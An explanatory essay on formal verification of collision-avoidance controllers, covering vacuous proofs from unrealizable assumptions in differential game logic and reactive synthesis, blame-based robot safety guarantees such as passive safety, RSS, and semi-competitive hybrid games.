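*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) uses the same task as its example. It models the car and its supervisor in Event-B, a method where engineers add detail to a simple model in steps and prove that each step preserves the properties of the one before. According to the paper, the original collision rules are necessary but not sufficient for pulling over. A car that starts too late or finds no gap can still drive safely, but the goal-aware rule does not guarantee it will reach the shoulder in time.

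## Can a controller win by making its opponent break the assumption?

In dGL the opponent loses as soon as it fails a test, even if the controller caused the failure. So if a proof assumes that the car behind keeps a safe distance, the controller may be able to win by making that impossible. Many traffic rules could have this problem because they concern the distance between two cars, which either driver can change.

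### The cut-in game

Suppose the controller's car is travelling at 20 m/s and is about to move into a lane where another car, the follower, is approaching at 30 m/s. The modeller assumes the follower keeps a safe distance of 15 metres and brakes at 4 to 8 m/s² when behind a slower car. Let g be the gap between the cars and u the speed at which it closes.

```
u = 10  →
  ⟨ (g := 1 ∪ g := 40);
    (?(g ≥ 15))^d;
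    (b := *)^d; (?(4 ≤ b ≤ 8))^d;
    (g′ = −u, u′ = −b & u ≥ 0)^d
  ⟩  g > 0
```

Angel, the controller, enters the lane either one metre or 40 metres ahead of the follower. Demon, the follower, must then pass the distance test, choose how hard to brake and decide how long the cars move, at most until their speeds match.

| Step | Cutting in at 1 metre | Entering at 40 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Distance test, g ≥ 15 | Demon fails and loses | Demon passes |
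| Braking test, 4 ≤ b ≤ 8 | The game is already over | Demon can pass |
| Motion | None | The gap shrinks by at most 12.5 metres |
| Winner | Angel | Angel |

Both moves win, so the formula is true. It stays true if the modeller deletes g := 40, leaving a controller that always cuts in one metre ahead. On a real road, the follower would need at least 6.25 metres to slow to the other car's speed, so it would hit that car after about a tenth of a second.

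The proof is correct, but in the model the follower is responsible for a distance that the controller chose. RSS avoids this mistake by requiring the car that cuts in to change its behaviour.

It is reasonable to let the controller win when the opponent fails a test, provided the opponent alone can cause the failure. In the cut-in game, however, the controller can cause it in a single move.

### Assumptions that nobody can meet

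A proof can also be vacuous because the assumptions contradict each other. If the modeller required the follower to brake at 4 m/s² or more and also at 3 m/s² or less, Demon would lose no matter what the controller did.

The bounded-time aircraft game by Cleaveland and colleagues carries a similar risk. Unlike their first models, it requires ACAS X to retest an old advisory before keeping it, so a run cannot continue if no safe advisory is left.

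A modeller can rule out a contradiction by finding a run in which both players pass all their tests. The cut-in game has such a run, because the controller can enter 40 metres ahead and the follower can brake. But this check does not detect that the controller can also win by cutting in.

### When software looks for the strategy

Forced violations are a familiar problem in reactive synthesis, where software constructs a controller from a specification, usually for a system with finitely many states. The specification typically has the form "assumption → guarantee", which is true whenever the assumption is false. A synthesis tool may therefore return a strategy that satisfies the formula by making the assumption fail.

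*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises to win a match if none of his players gets injured. He can keep his promise by injuring one himself.

Their technical example is a system that must answer every request in the next time step, assuming that requests keep coming forever and that nobody repeats a request before receiving an answer. A system that never answers satisfies this specification, because its users can make at most one request without breaking the second assumption, and if they then stop, they break the first.

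A common remedy is to consider which side breaks its rules first. Under the semantics of GR(1), a class of specifications that tools can solve efficiently, the system must obey its safety rules for as long as the environment obeys its own. This rules out the silent system, because it misses a deadline before its users have broken any of their own rules. But if the specification requires only an eventual answer, the system has no deadline to miss and can stay silent again.

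Checking which violation comes first does not help in the cut-in game either. At a gap of one metre, the follower has already broken its distance rule, but the cars have not touched, so the controller has not yet broken its guarantee.

Another option is to rank the outcomes. The assumption and the guarantee can each hold or fail, which gives four combinations. The usual formula rejects only the one where the assumption holds and the guarantee fails, and treats the other three as equally good. Bloem and colleagues describe a cooperative ranking in which the best outcome satisfies both and the worst satisfies neither. Under this ranking, entering 40 metres ahead scores higher than cutting in. They review several ways to build controllers that cooperate or do their best when an assumption fails, and conclude that each falls short in at least one respect.

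### Assuming only what the opponent can keep

*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) studies how to repair specifications that no system can satisfy. It requires an assumption to be realizable for the environment, meaning the environment has a strategy for keeping it whatever the system does.

In one example, a system has to keep its output signal on until an input signal arrives, so it cannot succeed if the input never comes. Assuming that the input eventually comes solves the problem. Assuming that the output eventually goes on also makes the formula satisfiable, but only because the system can make the assumption false by keeping the output off forever. The environment does not control the output, so this assumption is not realizable.

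*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) defines an environment assumption as a non-empty set of environment strategies, so at least one strategy must satisfy the assumption.

The distance rule in the cut-in game is not realizable, because the follower cannot keep 15 metres away from a car that has just moved in one metre ahead. The braking rule is realizable, since the follower can always brake at 4 m/s² or more. If the modeller removes the distance test and keeps only the braking rule, cutting in leads to a collision and Angel loses, but she still wins by entering 40 metres ahead. A controller that can only cut in therefore has no winning strategy, which is the correct result.

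*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a robot forklift whose specification made an unrealizable assumption, that its distance sensor would be clear after a turn. The developers had inspected the controller and found no fault, but when they ran it, the forklift turned in a corner of the room, faced another wall and stopped. The environment could not guarantee the assumption because the robot was free to drive into a corner.

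Chatterjee and colleagues also want an assumption to restrict the environment as little as possible. For the safety part of the assumption, they compute the states from which the two players could still succeed by working together, then forbid only the environment moves that leave those states.

Their algorithm works on finite graphs, but the same idea applies to the cut-in game. Suppose the follower may initially choose any braking rate from 0 to 8 m/s². If the controller cuts in 40 metres ahead, the cars avoid a collision only if the follower brakes harder than 1.25 m/s², so the method forbids weaker braking. If the controller cuts in one metre ahead, even full braking can't prevent a collision, so the method places no restriction on the follower and the controller loses.

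There is not always a single weakest assumption. Suppose a system can succeed by keeping a signal on until input A arrives, or by keeping it off until input B arrives. Assuming that A will arrive is enough, and so is assuming that B will. But assuming only that one of them will arrive is not enough, because the system has to set its signal before it knows which. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that a unique smallest safety assumption exists under certain extra conditions, though *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) disputes this. For fairness assumptions, Chatterjee and colleagues show that finding the smallest set of moves is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm exists for large games.

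Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, give up this search for a minimum. They require three properties instead:

- The assumption is sufficient: the system can win from every state from which the two players could win together.
- It is implementable: the environment can keep it against every system strategy.
- It is permissive: it excludes no play in which the system reaches its goal.

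In the cut-in game, requiring the follower to brake at 4 m/s² or more is sufficient and implementable but not permissive. For example, the rule forbids braking at 2 m/s² when the car ahead is 40 metres away, even though the follower would close only 25 metres and avoid a collision. The limit of 1.25 m/s² is sufficient, implementable and permissive.

Permissiveness matters when different teams design the two sides, because one team's assumption becomes the other's requirement. For example, if the follower is a bus with standing passengers, its designers may need it to brake gently. Anand and colleagues prove that an assumption with all three properties always exists for the finite games they study. Their algorithm finds one in time at most proportional to the fourth power of the number of positions.

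### Checking whether the controller can force a failure

A modeller who wants to keep an existing assumption can test it by giving the controller a goal that is always false. By Platzer's definitions, Angel can win

⟨α⟩ false

only if she can force Demon to fail a test or leave him without a permitted move, since no finished play reaches the goal. In the cut-in game this formula is true, because Angel can choose g := 1. Without the distance test it is false, because Demon can always brake and end the motion safely within the rules.

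Hybrid games are determined, so if ⟨α⟩ false does not hold in a state, Demon has a strategy to get through the game from there. Bloem and colleagues describe the corresponding check in reactive synthesis, which swaps the roles and tests whether the environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the system does.

Demon can leave a loop he controls before starting a round that he cannot finish, so the formula ⟨α^×⟩ false is never true, even if Angel could make Demon fail in the next round. The modeller has to check a single round α instead, starting from every state that satisfies the loop's invariant.

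Even then, the opponent may have to do something unrealistic to pass its test. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a car that must stop before stationary obstacles. The paper uses dGL's one-player forerunner, differential dynamic logic, in which a run that fails a test drops out of the analysis.

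At the start of each round, the environment chooses the obstacle's position, which must leave the car enough room to brake. This assumption looks reasonable, since no controller could avoid an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car. A separate program then requests an acceleration, and the safety controller decides whether to allow it. The controller is faulty because it checks only that the car will not reach the obstacle before the next decision and ignores the distance the car will then need to stop.

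Suppose the car is at rest one metre from the obstacle. Its controller makes a decision once a second. The car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 3 m/s². The program requests 1.8 m/s², and the controller allows the request because even at 2 m/s² the car would travel only one metre in the next second. One second later the car is 0.1 metres from the obstacle, moving at 1.8 m/s, and needs 0.54 metres to stop. It cannot avoid hitting the obstacle if the obstacle stays where it is.

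In the model, however, the environment must choose a position at least 0.54 metres ahead of the car. So the obstacle, which is supposed to be stationary, jumps forward and the car keeps driving. KeYmaera X accepts the proof with the invariant that the car has not passed the obstacle.

The environment can always pass its test here by moving the obstacle far enough away, so checking whether the environment can get stuck finds no problem. Selvaraj and colleagues therefore require that, from every state satisfying the invariant, the environment can choose each behaviour the proof is meant to cover. In this model, those behaviours include leaving the obstacle in place.

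The weak invariant fails this check, because it allows the car to be 0.1 metres from the obstacle at 1.8 m/s. A stronger invariant requires enough room to brake at all times:

v² ≤ 2B(x_c − x),

where v is the car's speed, B its braking rate, x its position and x_c the obstacle's. This passes the check, but the faulty controller does not preserve it, so the proof fails. The corrected controller allows acceleration only if the car could accelerate fully until the next decision and still stop in time. In the example it needs 1.67 metres, so it does not let the car set off.

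### Forbidding the controller to obstruct

Some useful assumptions are not realizable for the opponent because the controller could always block them. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives the example of two robots in a maze with two rows of three cells, where a robot can change rows only in the middle column. The controller's robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, and it may assume that the other robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right.

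This assumption guarantees that the other robot will not block the middle column forever. But the controller's robot can break the assumption by parking in one of the other robot's corners. If we required that the other robot be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the controller does, we would therefore have to exclude this assumption, even though two reasonable robots could easily share the maze. Bloem and colleagues call this kind of requirement "rather strong".

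Majumdar and colleagues gave the problem to a synthesis tool called slugs. It produced a strategy in which the controller's robot waits until the other robot has moved to the upper row, then goes to the lower left corner and stays there forever. The controller's robot never visits the upper left corner, but it wins because the other robot can no longer return to the lower left.

Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumption and restrict the controller's strategy instead. They call a strategy non-conflicting if, after any finite sequence of moves, the other player can still fulfil the assumption. Parking in the corner violates this condition. Their algorithm finds a strategy in which the robots take turns in the middle column and both keep reaching their corners. Its running time grows with the square of the number of positions, as it does for the standard GR(1) algorithm.

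A single run does not show whether a strategy is non-conflicting. If the other robot never returns to its corner, it may have been blocked or may have chosen to stay away. Which one happened depends on what else the robot could have done. Majumdar and colleagues therefore cannot express the requirement as an additional goal for each run and need a new algorithm.

In dGL, a test can itself contain a statement about a game. If β is the part of the cut-in game that follows Angel's choice, the modeller can insert the test

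?([β] true)

for Angel immediately before β. She now loses unless Demon has a way to pass all his remaining tests. In this game the condition amounts to g ≥ 15, so cutting in at one metre loses and entering at 40 metres still wins.

This repair can require more caution than the braking rule alone. If Angel entered 14 metres ahead, a follower braking at 4 m/s² would still stay clear by 1.5 metres, but she would lose for making the follower break the 15-metre distance rule. Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on whether the 15 metres serve a purpose the model leaves out, such as covering the follower's reaction time.

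### A controller that never has to act

An assumption can also be so strong that the controller makes no difference. Suppose the modeller assumed that the follower stays at least 15 metres behind throughout the motion. The assumption would then include the goal, and every controller would win.

Selvaraj and colleagues give a less obvious example using their faulty car controller. They add the assumption that the program requesting accelerations never lets the car travel further than its braking distance before the next decision. The environment always leaves at least that much room, so the car cannot hit the obstacle even if the safety controller does nothing. The theorem is true, but it provides no evidence about the controller. The car also starts at rest, where its braking distance is zero, so under this assumption it can never move.

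Checking that a safe run exists does not reveal the problem, because the car can safely stand still. Selvaraj and colleagues suggest removing the controller from the model and trying to prove that each round still preserves the invariant. If the proof succeeds, the original theorem did not depend on the controller.

With the stronger invariant, the corrected controller passes both this check and the one for obstacles that move out of the way. The same controller can still be proved safe with the weak invariant, but it then fails the combined checks. A failed check does not prove that the controller is faulty, because the invariant may be too weak.

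## What does a controller promise when it promises only not to be at fault?

In the cut-in game, the follower lost as soon as it broke a rule. A designer can instead leave the opponent all its moves and change what counts as a loss for the controller. Suppose a robot is at position p_r and an obstacle, such as a pedestrian, is at p_o. Full collision avoidance has the goal

‖p_r − p_o‖ > 0,

which means that there is always some distance between them. A blame-based guarantee has a weaker goal, for example

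v_r ≠ 0 → ‖p_r − p_o‖ > 0,

where v_r is the robot's speed. The distance now has to be positive only while the robot is moving. If somebody walks into the robot after it has stopped, the robot still wins.

Weakening a goal never shrinks the winning region, and here the region grows considerably. A robot that must avoid every collision has no winning strategy against a faster pursuer. If it must only avoid being at fault, it wins from any state in which it is at rest or can stop before the pursuer arrives.

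A weaker goal also differs from a test because it lets the game continue after the opponent misbehaves. For example, a robot that somebody has bumped into must still avoid driving into the next person.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Inevitable collision states*, Fraichard and Asama (2004) named the situations a robot should never enter. In an inevitable collision state, the robot will eventually hit something whatever it does next.

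Fraichard (2007) argues in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* that, to stay out of such states, a robot generally has to consider its own dynamics, the future movement of everything around it, and an unlimited stretch of time. A robot that moves along a line at speed v and can change speed at a rate of up to a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop in front of a fixed object. If the object is approaching at speed w, the robot has to brake and then reverse until it is retreating at speed w, which requires an initial gap of (v + w)²/(2a). If both speeds are 1 m/s and a is 1 m/s², the required gap increases from half a metre to two metres.

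Fraichard then examined the methods that tour-guide robots and an automated wheelchair had used in crowded public places. Each method violated at least one of his criteria, yet the machines had run for long periods without noticeable collision problems. He conjectured that this was only because people had kept out of their way. He suggested that the same robots could have caused collisions if the people around them had been blind. In *Motion Safety with People* (2015), he still called the subject an open problem.

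A robot that sees only part of its surroundings cannot in general rule out every collision. In *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, Fraichard and Bouraine therefore settle for passive motion safety, which means that if a collision is inevitable, the robot will be at rest when it happens. Mitsch and colleagues credit both this idea and a stricter version to a 2009 paper by Maček, Fraichard and two others.

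Mitsch and colleagues proved guarantees of this kind for the dynamic window method, which had steered three of the tour-guide robots in Fraichard's survey. The method considers only speeds at which the robot could stop before reaching an object, but it treats moving people as stationary. In *SafeGuardPF*, Rodrigues da Silva, Silva and colleagues (2016) proved passive safety for a different method, which steers the robot as though obstacles repelled it. They also demonstrated their controller on a real robot.

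### Static and passive safety

In Mitsch and colleagues' basic models, the robot drives forwards along curves. It accelerates at up to A, brakes at b and makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. It may always brake, but it may accelerate or choose a new curve only if the nearest obstacle is far enough away. The proofs cover every choice this rule allows, so they apply to any controller that follows it.

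We can use the delivery robot as an example if we now let it stop on the footpath. It travels at 0.5 m/s, accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s², and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds.

Static safety is full collision avoidance among obstacles that never move. The robot may accelerate if its distance from every obstacle is greater than

D = v_r²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(½Aε² + εv_r).

The first term is the braking distance from the current speed. The second is the distance the robot travels before its next decision, plus the extra braking distance it needs if it accelerates until then. For the delivery robot, the terms are 12.5 and 11 centimetres, so it has to stay about 24 centimetres from a wall or a lamp post.

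Passive safety has the weaker goal given at the beginning of this section. It assumes only that obstacles move no faster than a known speed V. The robot takes at most

T = v_r/b + (A/b + 1)ε

seconds to come to rest, and an obstacle may approach throughout that time. The distance must therefore be greater than

D + VT.

For the delivery robot, T is 0.7 seconds. If pedestrians walk at up to 1.5 m/s, they can approach by 1.05 metres, and the required distance is about 1.29 metres. (Mitsch and colleagues' table of example distances for passive safety repeats the values for static safety, probably by mistake, so anyone who needs such numbers should calculate them from the formula.)

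The invariant behind the proof is

v_r ≠ 0 → ‖p_r − p_o‖ > v_r²/(2b) + Vv_r/b.

While the robot brakes, the left side of the inequality falls by at most v_r + V metres per second, because at worst the robot and the obstacle drive straight at each other. The right side falls at exactly that rate, so the inequality stays true until the robot has stopped. After that, the obstacle cannot violate the invariant.

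Earlier, the delivery robot could set off only when nobody was within 9 metres of its route. Under passive safety, it can start moving as soon as nobody is within 31 centimetres. Once it has reached 0.5 m/s, it can keep that speed if nobody comes within about 1.08 metres. This distance is shorter than 1.29 metres because a refined condition uses the acceleration the robot has chosen instead of the maximum. The robot can therefore cross a busy path in stages and stop whenever somebody gets too close.

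Mitsch and colleagues also let obstacles change speed and direction any number of times between the robot's decisions, and passive safety still holds.

Passive safety does not guarantee that a robot will get through an intersection, because a pedestrian could block its way forever. To prove that the robot can get through, Mitsch and colleagues must also assume that the obstacle never slows below a minimum speed. If an obstacle is 3 metres from the crossing point and always moves at 0.5 m/s or more, it will have passed within 6 seconds, and the robot can then go.

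### Leaving room for others

Mitsch and colleagues object that passive safety allows a robot to "go kamikaze" and stop where others cannot avoid it. Suppose the delivery robot rolls onto a cycle path at 0.5 m/s, straight towards a cyclist approaching at 6 m/s. It starts braking when she is 3.2 metres away and stops half a second later, with less than 8 centimetres between them. She hits it, but passive safety still holds because the robot was at rest.

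Passive-friendly safety rules this out. It assumes that an obstacle reacts within τ seconds and then brakes at b_o or more, so it needs at most

F = τV + V²/(2b_o)

metres to stop. The robot must leave at least this much room when it comes to rest. One way to write the goal is

v_r ≠ 0 → ‖p_r − p_o‖ > F,

since a distance that exceeds F whenever the robot is moving cannot have dropped below F at the moment it stops. The robot may accelerate only if the distance is greater than

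D + VT + F.

If a pedestrian needs half a second to react and brakes at 1.5 m/s², F is 1.5 metres, and the delivery robot has to keep about 2.79 metres away instead of 1.29. For the cyclist, who needs one second to react and brakes at 3 m/s², F is 12 metres. The robot would have to stop while she was still at least that far away, or not enter the cycle path.

Mitsch and colleagues write the goal differently because they also want to prove that the obstacle has some way to stop in the room it gets. They give two versions, and neither quite expresses the promise. In one, the obstacle's stopping distance appears only as a condition, so the formula guarantees that an obstacle with enough room can stop but does not require the robot to leave that room. The other requires the distance at all times, which a stationary robot cannot ensure if somebody walks up to it. The distance condition for acceleration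 does not have this problem.

### Ignoring what the robot cannot see

Passive safety can also demand too much. If a pedestrian walks one metre behind the delivery robot, the robot has to stop, even though it could simply drive away from her. Mitsch and colleagues therefore introduced passive orientation safety, which makes the robot responsible only for obstacles in its field of view. Its goal is

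v_r ≠ 0 → (‖p_r − p_o‖ > 0 ∨ (Visible ≤ 0 ∧ |β| < γ)).

The variable Visible is positive if the robot could see the obstacle when it chose its current curve. The angle β measures how far the robot has travelled around that curve since then, and γ is the width of its field of view. The part after "∨" excuses a collision with an obstacle that the robot could not see, provided the robot has stayed within the area it could see.

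The robot has to keep the passive distance, D + VT, only from visible obstacles. In addition, it must be able to stop before it leaves the area it saw when it chose the curve. On a curve of radius r, it leaves that area after travelling γ|r| metres, so the second condition is

γ|r| > D.

With a field of view of 60 degrees (about 1.05 radians), the delivery robot can turn with any radius above 22 centimetres. At 2 m/s, the radius would have to be more than 2.3 metres. A robot that turned more tightly could drive into something that had been just outside its view.

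### Which promise is stronger?

Suppose a collision happens. Whether the robot has broken its promise depends on the guarantee:

| Collision | Full avoidance | Passive-friendly | Passive | Passive orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drives into somebody it can see | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Somebody runs into the moving robot from outside its field of view | Broken | Broken | Broken | Kept |
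| The robot stops just in front of a cyclist, who hits it | Broken | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| Somebody with plenty of room walks into the stationary robot | Broken | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Passive-friendly safety implies passive safety, which implies passive orientation safety. Full avoidance also implies passive safety, but it does not imply passive-friendly safety. For example, a very agile robot might let a cyclist come within a metre and then dart away. It would avoid every collision, but just before it moved, the cyclist would not have had room to stop.

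Static safety keeps the strongest goal but assumes that obstacles cannot move, so it does not belong in this order. V is then zero, and the passive distance shrinks to the static one.

### What if everybody keeps the promise?

Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, require that under a driving policy such as RSS, nobody who follows the policy is to blame for an accident, and at least one party is to blame for every accident. Without the second requirement, a policy could permit every kind of driving and hold nobody responsible, and a controller's promise not to be at fault would then prevent no accidents.

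Passive safety meets the second requirement. Two robots can collide only if at least one of them is moving, and a robot that is moving when it collides has broken its promise. So if all robots and people keep the promise, no collisions happen.

Two robots can collide even when both satisfy passive orientation safety. Mitsch and colleagues describe two robots that drive side by side and see only a narrow area in front of them. If their paths cross, they may collide, and from each robot's point of view the other is at fault because it came from outside the field of view. Mitsch and colleagues say that such collisions cannot happen if every robot and obstacle watches the full 180 degrees in front of it, or if lane markings that both robots can see keep their paths apart.

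A robust guarantee does not depend on others in this way. An aircraft that can out-accelerate an intruder stays clear even if the intruder's pilot ignores every rule, as long as the intruder keeps within its physical limits. Passive safety suits machines that can retreat to a harmless state, so it would not help an aircraft, which can't stop and wait in flight.

Blame-based guarantees need assumptions too. If a pedestrian runs at 3 m/s when the proof assumes at most 1.5 m/s, the delivery robot may still be moving when they collide.

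### A stationary robot is not always harmless

Stopping reduces the force of a collision more when the party that stops is the faster one. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s is about to hit a pedestrian who is walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. If the car stops first, they meet at 1.5 m/s instead of 11.5 m/s. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so it falls by about 98 per cent. When the cyclist rides into the delivery robot, the robot's stop lowers the energy by only about 15 per cent, because nearly all the speed at which they meet comes from the cyclist.

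On a motorway, stopping can create the danger. The distance condition for passive safety applies in every direction, including behind the car. A car that drives steadily at 30 m/s, brakes at 8 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds needs about 175 metres clear all around if other cars may drive equally fast. Whenever another car comes closer than that, the first car has to brake hard and may end up stopped in the middle of the motorway. RSS would allow the same car to follow another at 30 metres, even with a slower response, because RSS assumes the car in front won't reverse or brake too hard.

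Passive-friendly safety requires the car to stop only where the drivers around it have room to react. But if those drivers take one second to react and brake at 4 m/s², the distance the car must keep from them rises to about 317 metres, which is impractical in ordinary traffic. The promise also depends on those drivers seeing the stationary car in time. They need 142.5 metres to stop, so if a bend hides the car until they are 80 metres away, they can't stop before reaching it, even if the car left the required distance.

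Passive orientation safety lets the car ignore traffic behind it and keep driving. This suits roads with lanes, where others can easily tell which way a car is going and what it can see. But it shifts responsibility for rear-end collisions to the drivers behind.

### Fault in a formula and fault in the world

Under the passive formula, fault depends only on whether the robot was moving at the moment of contact. A court would consider other facts, and might well hold the robot's operator responsible for the cyclist's injuries although the robot is not at fault under the formula. Conversely, if somebody runs into the back of a robot that is rolling along slowly, the robot violates the formula, although few people would call the collision its fault.

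A more detailed formula could settle these two cases, but an online debate about RSS shows how hard fault is to define in general. The forum post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* argues that safety among several agents means not causing harm, and that RSS comes close to defining this formally. One commenter replied that if a saboteur pours oil on the road and a car slides into another, the saboteur is at fault. If the oil came from a lorry that tipped over, the lorry driver might be at fault. If the road was icy, perhaps nobody is, or perhaps the city is, because it could have spread salt earlier.

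The commenter pointed out that it is too strict to blame the car whenever it could have avoided the crash by acting differently. If somebody removes a stop sign and a car drives into the junction and crashes, the car could have avoided the crash by recognising that the junction was risky, but the post argues that we don't blame human drivers in such cases.

Another commenter doubted that either side of the debate cared about responsibility for its own sake, and had read the post as claiming that certain outcomes could be proved impossible. The post shows how easily responsibility and impossibility get confused. It originally stated that cars following the rules would only *have* accidents if their sensors were wrong. After the objection, its author changed "have" to "cause", which turned the claim from a robust guarantee into a blame-based one.

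The paper's main reply was that the alternative is unreasonable, because a system that counts as safe only when no harm ever occurs around it would need the power to control everyone else. That is a good argument against requiring a car on an open street to avoid every collision, but it doesn't show that fault is the right thing to measure. A guarantee could instead limit how fast the car may be going when it hits somebody, whoever is to blame.

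Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, suggested in the same discussion that the field should speak of "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measure progress by how far it can reduce those assumptions. The author added the phrase to the title. The correction is useful but incomplete, because a guarantee can also be weak in its goal. A reader needs to know both what the proof assumes about others and which collisions it still allows.

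### Blameless but harmful

Some critics suspect that manufacturers like blame-based guarantees because they reduce liability. Shashua (2017), the chief executive of Mobileye and one of the inventors of RSS, calls this a misunderstanding in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*. He agrees that human judgment includes avoiding accidents as well as blame, and points out that RSS lets a car break a traffic law, for instance by crossing a solid line, to avoid a collision.

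He also reports that his company compared RSS with a US government classification that groups 99.4 per cent of six million crashes into 37 scenarios. He says that all 37 fit the model and that none revealed a conflict with common sense about who was to blame. But this is a company's assessment of its own model, and it covers who is to blame, not how many people would be hurt in crashes that are somebody else's fault.

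Avoiding blame and avoiding harm sometimes require different actions. RSS does not let a car avoid one collision by causing another, even if the second seems less serious. If a child runs into the road and the only way to miss her is to scrape an empty parked car, the car may brake but must not swerve. Shashua defends this rule by arguing that severity is subjective and that the car might not know something crucial, such as whether there is a baby in the back seat of the other vehicle. He adds that society could choose differently. RSS could assign responsibility for the whole chain of events to whoever started it, which he calls "blame transitivity", but its designers left this out.

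Even people who favour blame-based guarantees disagree here. The forum post expresses the hope that a self-driving car would swerve away from a vehicle speeding towards it, even if it then hit a stationary object or another car, provided this reduced the damage.

Passive safety can similarly discourage a robot from getting out of the way. Suppose a forklift is moving towards the stationary delivery robot at up to 5 m/s. Once the forklift is within about one metre, the robot may no longer set off, because the forklift might hit it while it is moving. The robot is certain to keep its promise if it stays put, but might break it by trying to get away. RSS, by contrast, requires a car to get out of the way if it can do so safely.

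Designers can reduce this problem without a new proof when the robot has several permitted moves. All of them keep the promise, but some may risk much more harm than others, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing among them. The dynamic window method already picks the permitted move that brings the robot closest to its goal. It could also favour moves that leave people more room. The robot would then stop before the cycle path, even though passive safety allows it to stop in the middle.

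## What changes if the opponent also wants to avoid the collision?

A blame-based guarantee still allows for a cyclist who rides into the robot on purpose. Real cyclists, drivers and pilots want to avoid collisions too, and proofs that assume this can yield winning strategies where adversarial proofs yield none. Butte and Platzer developed semi-competitive differential game logic for such proofs. It has the same games as dGL, but each player has a separate goal and knows the other's, so both may win or both may lose.

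Butte and Platzer assume that a player never loses on purpose. A player with several ways to reach her own goal picks one that lets the other player win too, if there is one. But a player who can no longer win does not help the other.

The formula ⟨α⟩(P, Q) is true in a state if Angel has a strategy for reaching her goal P in the game α, given that Demon's goal is Q and that each player helps the other when this doesn't compromise their own goal. Similarly, [α](P, Q) means that Demon has a strategy for reaching Q. Suppose Demon chooses between x := 1 and x := 0, and Angel needs x to be 1. An adversary would choose 0. If Demon's goal is "true", which every outcome satisfies, he chooses 1 because it helps Angel and he reaches his own goal either way.

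The logic would not be monotone without the assumption that an indifferent player helps. Suppose Demon's goal is also x = 1, so he chooses 1 and both players win. If we relax his goal to "true" and let him choose at random when he is indifferent, he may choose 0. Angel could then lose because Demon's goal became easier.

### Two aircraft at the same height

Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same altitude and will pass in 10 seconds. Each pilot has to climb or descend at 25 feet per second, and vertical speeds change instantly. Angel chooses first:

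```
⟨ (u := 1 ∪ u := −1);
  (w := 1 ∩ w := −1);
  h := 250(u − w) ⟩ (|h| > 100, Q)
```

Here u is Angel's direction, w is Demon's, and 1 means up. The aircraft pass 500 feet apart vertically if the pilots choose opposite directions, and collide if they choose the same one.

Angel loses against an adversarial Demon, because he copies her choice. Now suppose Demon's goal is also |h| > 100. If Angel climbs, Demon reaches his goal only by descending, so he descends. Likewise, he climbs if she descends. Angel therefore wins with either move.

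Her prospects depend on what Demon wants:

| Demon's goal Q | His reply if Angel climbs | Angel's winning moves |
|---|---|---|
| Cause a collision | Climb | None |
| Avoid a collision | Descend | Climb or descend |
| Climb, for example to clear a mountain | Climb | Descend |
| No preference ("true") | Descend | Climb or descend |

In the third row, Angel wins only because she knows Demon's goal. If she thought he merely wanted to avoid a collision, she might climb, and he would climb too and hit her.

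In this logic, a player either achieves the whole goal or loses. Suppose Demon wants to avoid a collision and also to climb, because he is behind schedule, but Angel can't descend. Demon can't do both, so he has already lost, and Angel can't count on him to avoid the collision. A real pilot would give up the climb. The logic is too cautious in this case, and a modeller may do better to leave conveniences such as the climb out of Demon's goal.

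In Butte and Platzer's own example, Angel pumps tomato juice into Demon's tank, and then Demon pumps orange juice into hers. Demon needs exactly 5 litres and Angel needs exactly 3. Angel would lose against an adversary, since Demon controls her supply. Here she gives him 5 litres and he gives her 3 in return. If she stopped at 4.9 litres, he would have lost and would have no reason to help her.

### Acting as one

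Butte and Platzer prove that every semi-competitive game splits into two ordinary ones:

⟨α⟩(P, Q) ↔ ⟨α⁻ᵈ⟩(P ∧ Q) ∨ ⟨α⟩P.

The game α⁻ᵈ is α with all of Demon's choices given to Angel. Angel therefore wins if one person making every choice could reach both goals, or if she can win against an adversary. Butte and Platzer (2025) call these conditions "win by cooperation" and "win by competition" in their talk slides, *Semi-Competitive Differential Hybrid Games*. In the aircraft game, the cooperative condition is true because one person could choose u = 1 and w = −1, but the competitive condition is false.

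The cooperative part works because, as long as both goals can still be reached together, whoever chooses next can keep it that way, and a semi-competitive player does. If the goals can't both be reached, at least one player will lose and has no reason to help. The players can therefore decide before the first move whether to cooperate or compete. It also follows that if both players have a winning strategy, a single run of the game reaches both goals.

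The equivalence lets engineers translate a semi-competitive formula into dGL, but they may then have to analyse two games instead of one. Butte and Platzer's rules delay the split into two cases, which happens only in the second-to-last step of their proof about the juice.

If both players' goals, P and Q, are "no collision", the cooperative part establishes only that some run of the model ends without one. Someone controlling both aircraft from a single computer would have to prove the same thing. Butte and Platzer consider central control infeasible for large numbers of aircraft. Their logic needs no central computer, but it assumes that the pilots coordinate as well as if they had one.

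Several precautions from adversarial proofs therefore stop working. For a modeller who knows nothing about the opponent's aims, the cautious choice for Q is ¬P, which turns the game back into an ordinary dGL game. Writing "true" for Q, which may seem natural, produces the most helpful opponent possible.

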